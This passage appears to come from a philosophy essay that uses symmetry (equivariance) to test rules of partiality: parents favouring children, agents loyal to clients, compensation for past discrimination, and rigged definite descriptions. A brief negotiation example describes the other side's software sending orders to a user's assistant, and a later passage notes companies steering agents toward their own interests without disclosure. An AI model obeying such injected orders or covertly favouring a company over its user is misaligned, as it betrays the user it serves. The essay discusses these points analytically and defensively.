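| After swapping Ann and Leila | Ruth–Leila, Omar–Ann | Ruth helps Leila, Omar helps Ann | Both help Ann |
| What equivariance requires after the swap | Ruth–Leila, Omar–Ann | Ruth helps Leila, Omar helps Ann | Both help Leila |

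The first rule is equivariant because the relationship moves with the people, but the second is not, because Ann keeps her advantage in every position.

The general proof is short. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight that person i may give to the well-being of person j, and set

wᵢⱼ = 1 + a Iᵢⱼ + b Pᵢⱼ

Here Iᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same person and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢⱼ is 1 if i is a parent of j and 0 otherwise. The number a is the extra weight for oneself and b the extra weight for one's child. A relabelling g moves the entry for i and j to the place for g(i) and g(j). It leaves I as it was, since each person is still identical only to themselves, and it turns P into gP. So

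W(gP) = 1 + aI + b(gP) = g W(P)

for every value of a and b. With four people, this holds for all 24 relabellings. If we add a bonus to Ann's column, it holds only for the six that leave Ann where she is.

Godwin's view sets both a and b to zero. Scheffler's permission allows a to be positive. If b is still zero, the weights have exactly the form λI + γ11ᵀ that Zaheer and colleagues found in every equivariant layer of a neural network. Accounts based on relationships make b positive, and all three views are symmetric.

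*Ethical credentials of partiality* describes a familiar argument for the impartial standpoint that starts from the observation that each person is special from their own perspective. Symmetry supports the step from "I matter" to "everyone matters", but not the further step to "everyone must matter equally to me", because that requires *a* to be zero.

Some philosophers had already argued that impartiality and partiality are compatible. Brian Barry argued in 1995 that impartial principles can permit partial behaviour. Brad Hooker distinguishes a rule that *requires* partiality from the partial *application* of a rule. If a rule requires parents to favour their own children, a judge who punishes strangers for neglecting theirs but excuses a friend applies the rule partially.

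Godwin could reply that he wanted more than this. He held that changing who is related to whom, without changing anyone's needs or usefulness, should not change who gets rescued. That is a second symmetry, like the swap of districts in the benefits office, and it does force b to be zero. The remaining disagreement is about whether to add this symmetry.

Symmetry also does not determine how large b should be. If people multiply the weight of a parent's life by ten, the rescuer in the fire counts the mother's life as 10,000 and saves her. If they multiply it by three, the rescuer counts it as 3,000 and saves Fénelon.

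Symmetry also does not determine which ties deserve weight. If P recorded which people belong to the same race, "everyone may favour their own race" would pass the test as easily as "everyone may favour their own child". Suppose that 140 members of a majority and 60 members of a minority apply for 100 jobs. Majority employers control 90 of the jobs, minority employers control ten, and all of them hire only from their own group. A majority applicant then has a 64% chance of a job and a minority applicant 17%. Everybody has the same permission, but it benefits the majority far more because majority employers control most of the jobs. Family partiality can have the same effect when rich parents pass on wealth and contacts, so a defence of parental love does not automatically justify every advantage parents can buy.

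### Acting for one side

A lawyer's tie to a client is easier to justify than kinship, because the lawyer agreed to take the client's side. Suppose Ruth wants to buy a boat that is worth £500 to her, and Omar would sell it for anything above £300. If they agree on a price p, Ruth gains 500 − p and Omar gains p − 300. The total is

(500 − p) + (p − 300) = 200

at any price between the two limits. An assistant that weighed both sides equally would therefore have no reason to prefer £310 to £490. If Omar's own agent pushed for £490 and Ruth's did not resist, Ruth would lose nearly all the benefit of the deal.

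"Each agent should favour its own client" is equivariant for the same reason as the rule for parents. If Ruth and Omar exchange roles, their agents' loyalties move with them. A mediator has a different role and should treat both sides alike. One agent cannot easily do both jobs. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* gives the example of an estate agent who cannot represent both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest, although many US states allow this if both agree.

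A representative can bargain loyally for a client and still judge the client's case impartially. Keller and Sarah Stroud have both argued that good friends tend to think well of each other, even when the evidence is unfavourable. A lawyer who judged a client's case this way would serve the client badly, because a client with a weak case needs to know it is weak.

Published rules for AI assistants combine loyalty to the user with limits that protect other people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) compares the assistant to a conscientious employee and sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from the developer who built the application, then those from the user. Text from web pages, tools and other outside sources has no authority unless someone in this chain grants it. If Omar's software sent a message ordering Ruth's assistant to accept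 £490, the assistant should treat the order as information about Omar's position.

Third parties still have some protection. Under the same rules, the assistant should consider their preferences when it interprets instructions, keep disruption to non-users low, and refuse to help with illegal acts. By default it should not mislead them. It should also keep the user's private information to itself, so Ruth's assistant could refuse to reveal her £500 limit but, on a natural reading, could not claim that the limit was £350. Human lawyers may have more freedom, because the American Bar Association's model rules forbid false statements of material fact to third parties, but under their commentary claims about what a client would accept ordinarily do not count as such. A user can override OpenAI's default with an explicit instruction, though OpenAI warns that using a model's output to mislead others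 may break its usage policies.

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests.

An assistant may work for someone other than the person typing. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant answers customers' questions but steers them towards the shop's own products, because the developer's instructions outrank the user's. That may be acceptable if customers know whose assistant it is. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why an AI system treats them as it does. But Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that companies may steer agents towards their own interests, and that no rule currently requires them to disclose such conflicts. It recommends a legal duty of loyalty for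 consumer agents, particularly in fields such as finance and health care. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* goes further and describes an agent that puts the consumer's interests above all others.

The law does not yet reflect these proposals. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have studied how to make an agent follow instructions but have given too little attention to loyalty and third parties, both central to the law of agency. Companies can also disclaim an agency relationship. Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer* quotes xAI's terms for business customers, as of April 2026, which say that the contract creates no agency between the company and the customer. In June 2026 the US senator Mark Warner released a draft bill that would impose duties of care and loyalty that users could not sign away. According to the news site Forkast,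 the bill would forbid agents from secretly favouring suppliers in return for kickbacks.

A duty to put the user first still needs limits. If Ruth's assistant could save her £10 by exposing a stranger's medical records, its relationship with her would not justify doing so. The formula for weights allows for this, since a client's interests can count for more while everyone else's still count.

### Remedies for past wrongs

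People who suffered discrimination may have a claim to better treatment now than people who did not. The kidney policy that gave Black transplant candidates back their lost waiting time is one example. Preferential treatment in jobs and university places is more controversial, and OpenAI instructs its models to take no side on it by default.

One argument for preferential treatment is that it compensates for past wrongs. In 1973 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that institutions that had excluded Black people and women could make amends by preferring them for jobs. She answered the objection that young white men had done nothing wrong by arguing that many of them had benefited from the exclusion. Robert Simon replied that this did not explain why the few white men who happened to apply should bear the whole burden, when many others had benefited as much or more.

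Alan Goldman added that the benefits might go to the wrong people. A preference for a whole group tends to help its best-qualified members, who may be those discrimination harmed least. Bernard Boxill replied that someone with a weaker claim to compensation still has a claim. Both points can be true, in which case preferential hiring would be a partial remedy that should not replace help for those who are worse off.

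Another argument is that past wrongs can make a test score understate a person's ability. If exclusion from good schools lowered Omar's test score by eight points, his score of 70 may indicate the same ability as a 78 from Ruth. An employer who takes this into account is trying to measure ability more accurately and choose the better candidate. This argument justifies an adjustment only as large as the error in the score, and none if the missed schooling has also left Omar less able to do the job.

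Critics object that preferential treatment repeats the original wrong, because it judges people by their group rather than their own characteristics. In 1977, Ronald Dworkin answered by distinguishing equal treatment from treatment *as an equal*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a court that sentences every accused person, innocent or guilty, to a year in prison. The court treats them all equally but ignores what each deserves. Dworkin thought that a white applicant rejected by a university had a right to equal concern when the university chose its policy, but no right to a policy that ignored race. A critic can accept the distinction and still deny that a policy based on race shows equal concern for the rejected applicant.

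A remedy can favour the victims of a past wrong without naming them. Suppose that the benefits office once rejected southern claimants out of prejudice, and Omar was one of them. Ruth and Omar now both score 4, so the even-handed rule pays each of them £50. The office adds a remedy that moves £10 from a claimant it never wronged to one it did, so Omar gets £60 and Ruth £40. If we swap their complete records, including the old rejection, Ruth gets £60 and Omar £40, so "favour whoever was wronged" is equivariant. The same is true of groups. Unlike "favour the south", "favour the district that the office wronged" would help the north if the north had been the victim. Basing the remedy on the wrong also gives the office a reason to stop once it has repaid its victims.

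In practice the office may not know whom it wronged. Suppose it wronged 80 of 100 southern claimants and ten of 100 northern ones. Extra payments to every southern claimant would reach 80 of the 90 victims and 20 people who were not victims. If the office required old letters as proof and only half the victims had kept them, it would reach 45 victims and nobody else. The kidney policy relied on personal records and missed some patients because they lacked that proof. The choice depends on whether it is worse to leave out victims or to pay people who were not harmed, and on how much the payments cost everyone else.

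In 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, but said universities could still consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. This lets universities respond to a person's history, but an applicant who writes well about theirs may gain more than one who suffered more.

### Which features should count

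All these rules pass the symmetry test because a relevant fact, such as being someone's parent, client or victim, is part of the input. But a designer who may add any fact to the input can justify almost any rule. Suppose Ann is the only person born in Leeds at 4.12 a.m. on 3 May 1990, and a rule written only to benefit her says that everyone must favour whoever was born in Leeds at that moment. The rule does not mention her name, and it is equivariant because the advantage moves to Leila if we swap Ann's complete record with Leila's.

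This trick always works if no two people have the same record. The designer can then assign any outcome to each record, and the system is still symmetric because swapping two people's records swaps their outcomes. Symmetry requires only that people with identical records get identical treatment. It takes few facts to make records different, since 33 yes-or-no questions have about 8.6 billion possible sets of answers, more than the number of people alive. At the other extreme, a designer who leaves out every fact has to treat everyone the same, however different their needs.

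The philosopher John Rawls saw this problem and, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), required principles of justice to avoid both proper names and "rigged definite descriptions", such as the one about Leeds. But no formal test separates a rigged description from a relevant one. "Whoever was born to Ruth" also picks out only Ann, yet being Ann's mother may be the best reason Ruth has for saving her.

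Definitions of impartiality often assume that we already know which considerations should count. John Stuart Mill wrote that to be impartial is to be "exclusively influenced by the considerations which it is supposed ought to influence" the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a similar circularity in accounts of an ideal observer who always judges correctly. OpenAI's fairness rule, which tells models to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details, has the same gap. The company fills part of it with examples. An assistant asked to write an advertisement for a flatmate should leave out "no white people" but include "no parents" if the user wants it. The two requests have the same form, and only a moral judgement about race and parenthood distinguishes them.

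Philosophers have proposed tests for such judgements. Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. T. M. Scanlon asked which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Both tests give a reason to reject the Leeds rule, which symmetry does not, because people who imagine losing under it would obviously object. The tests are less decisive about family, because people who did not know whether they would have loving parents might disagree about how much parents may do for their own children.

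These tests also depend on whose objections count. The economist Amartya Sen criticised Rawls for a "closed" impartiality, which considers only the members of one society. This can leave the society's shared prejudices unexamined and outsiders unheard. The question is sharper for animals. Singer compares favouring one's own species with favouring one's own race, while Scanlon thinks that being "of human born" is a strong reason to give someone the same status as other humans. Under either view, a rule can treat everyone it covers alike, but the two views differ on which creatures it should cover.
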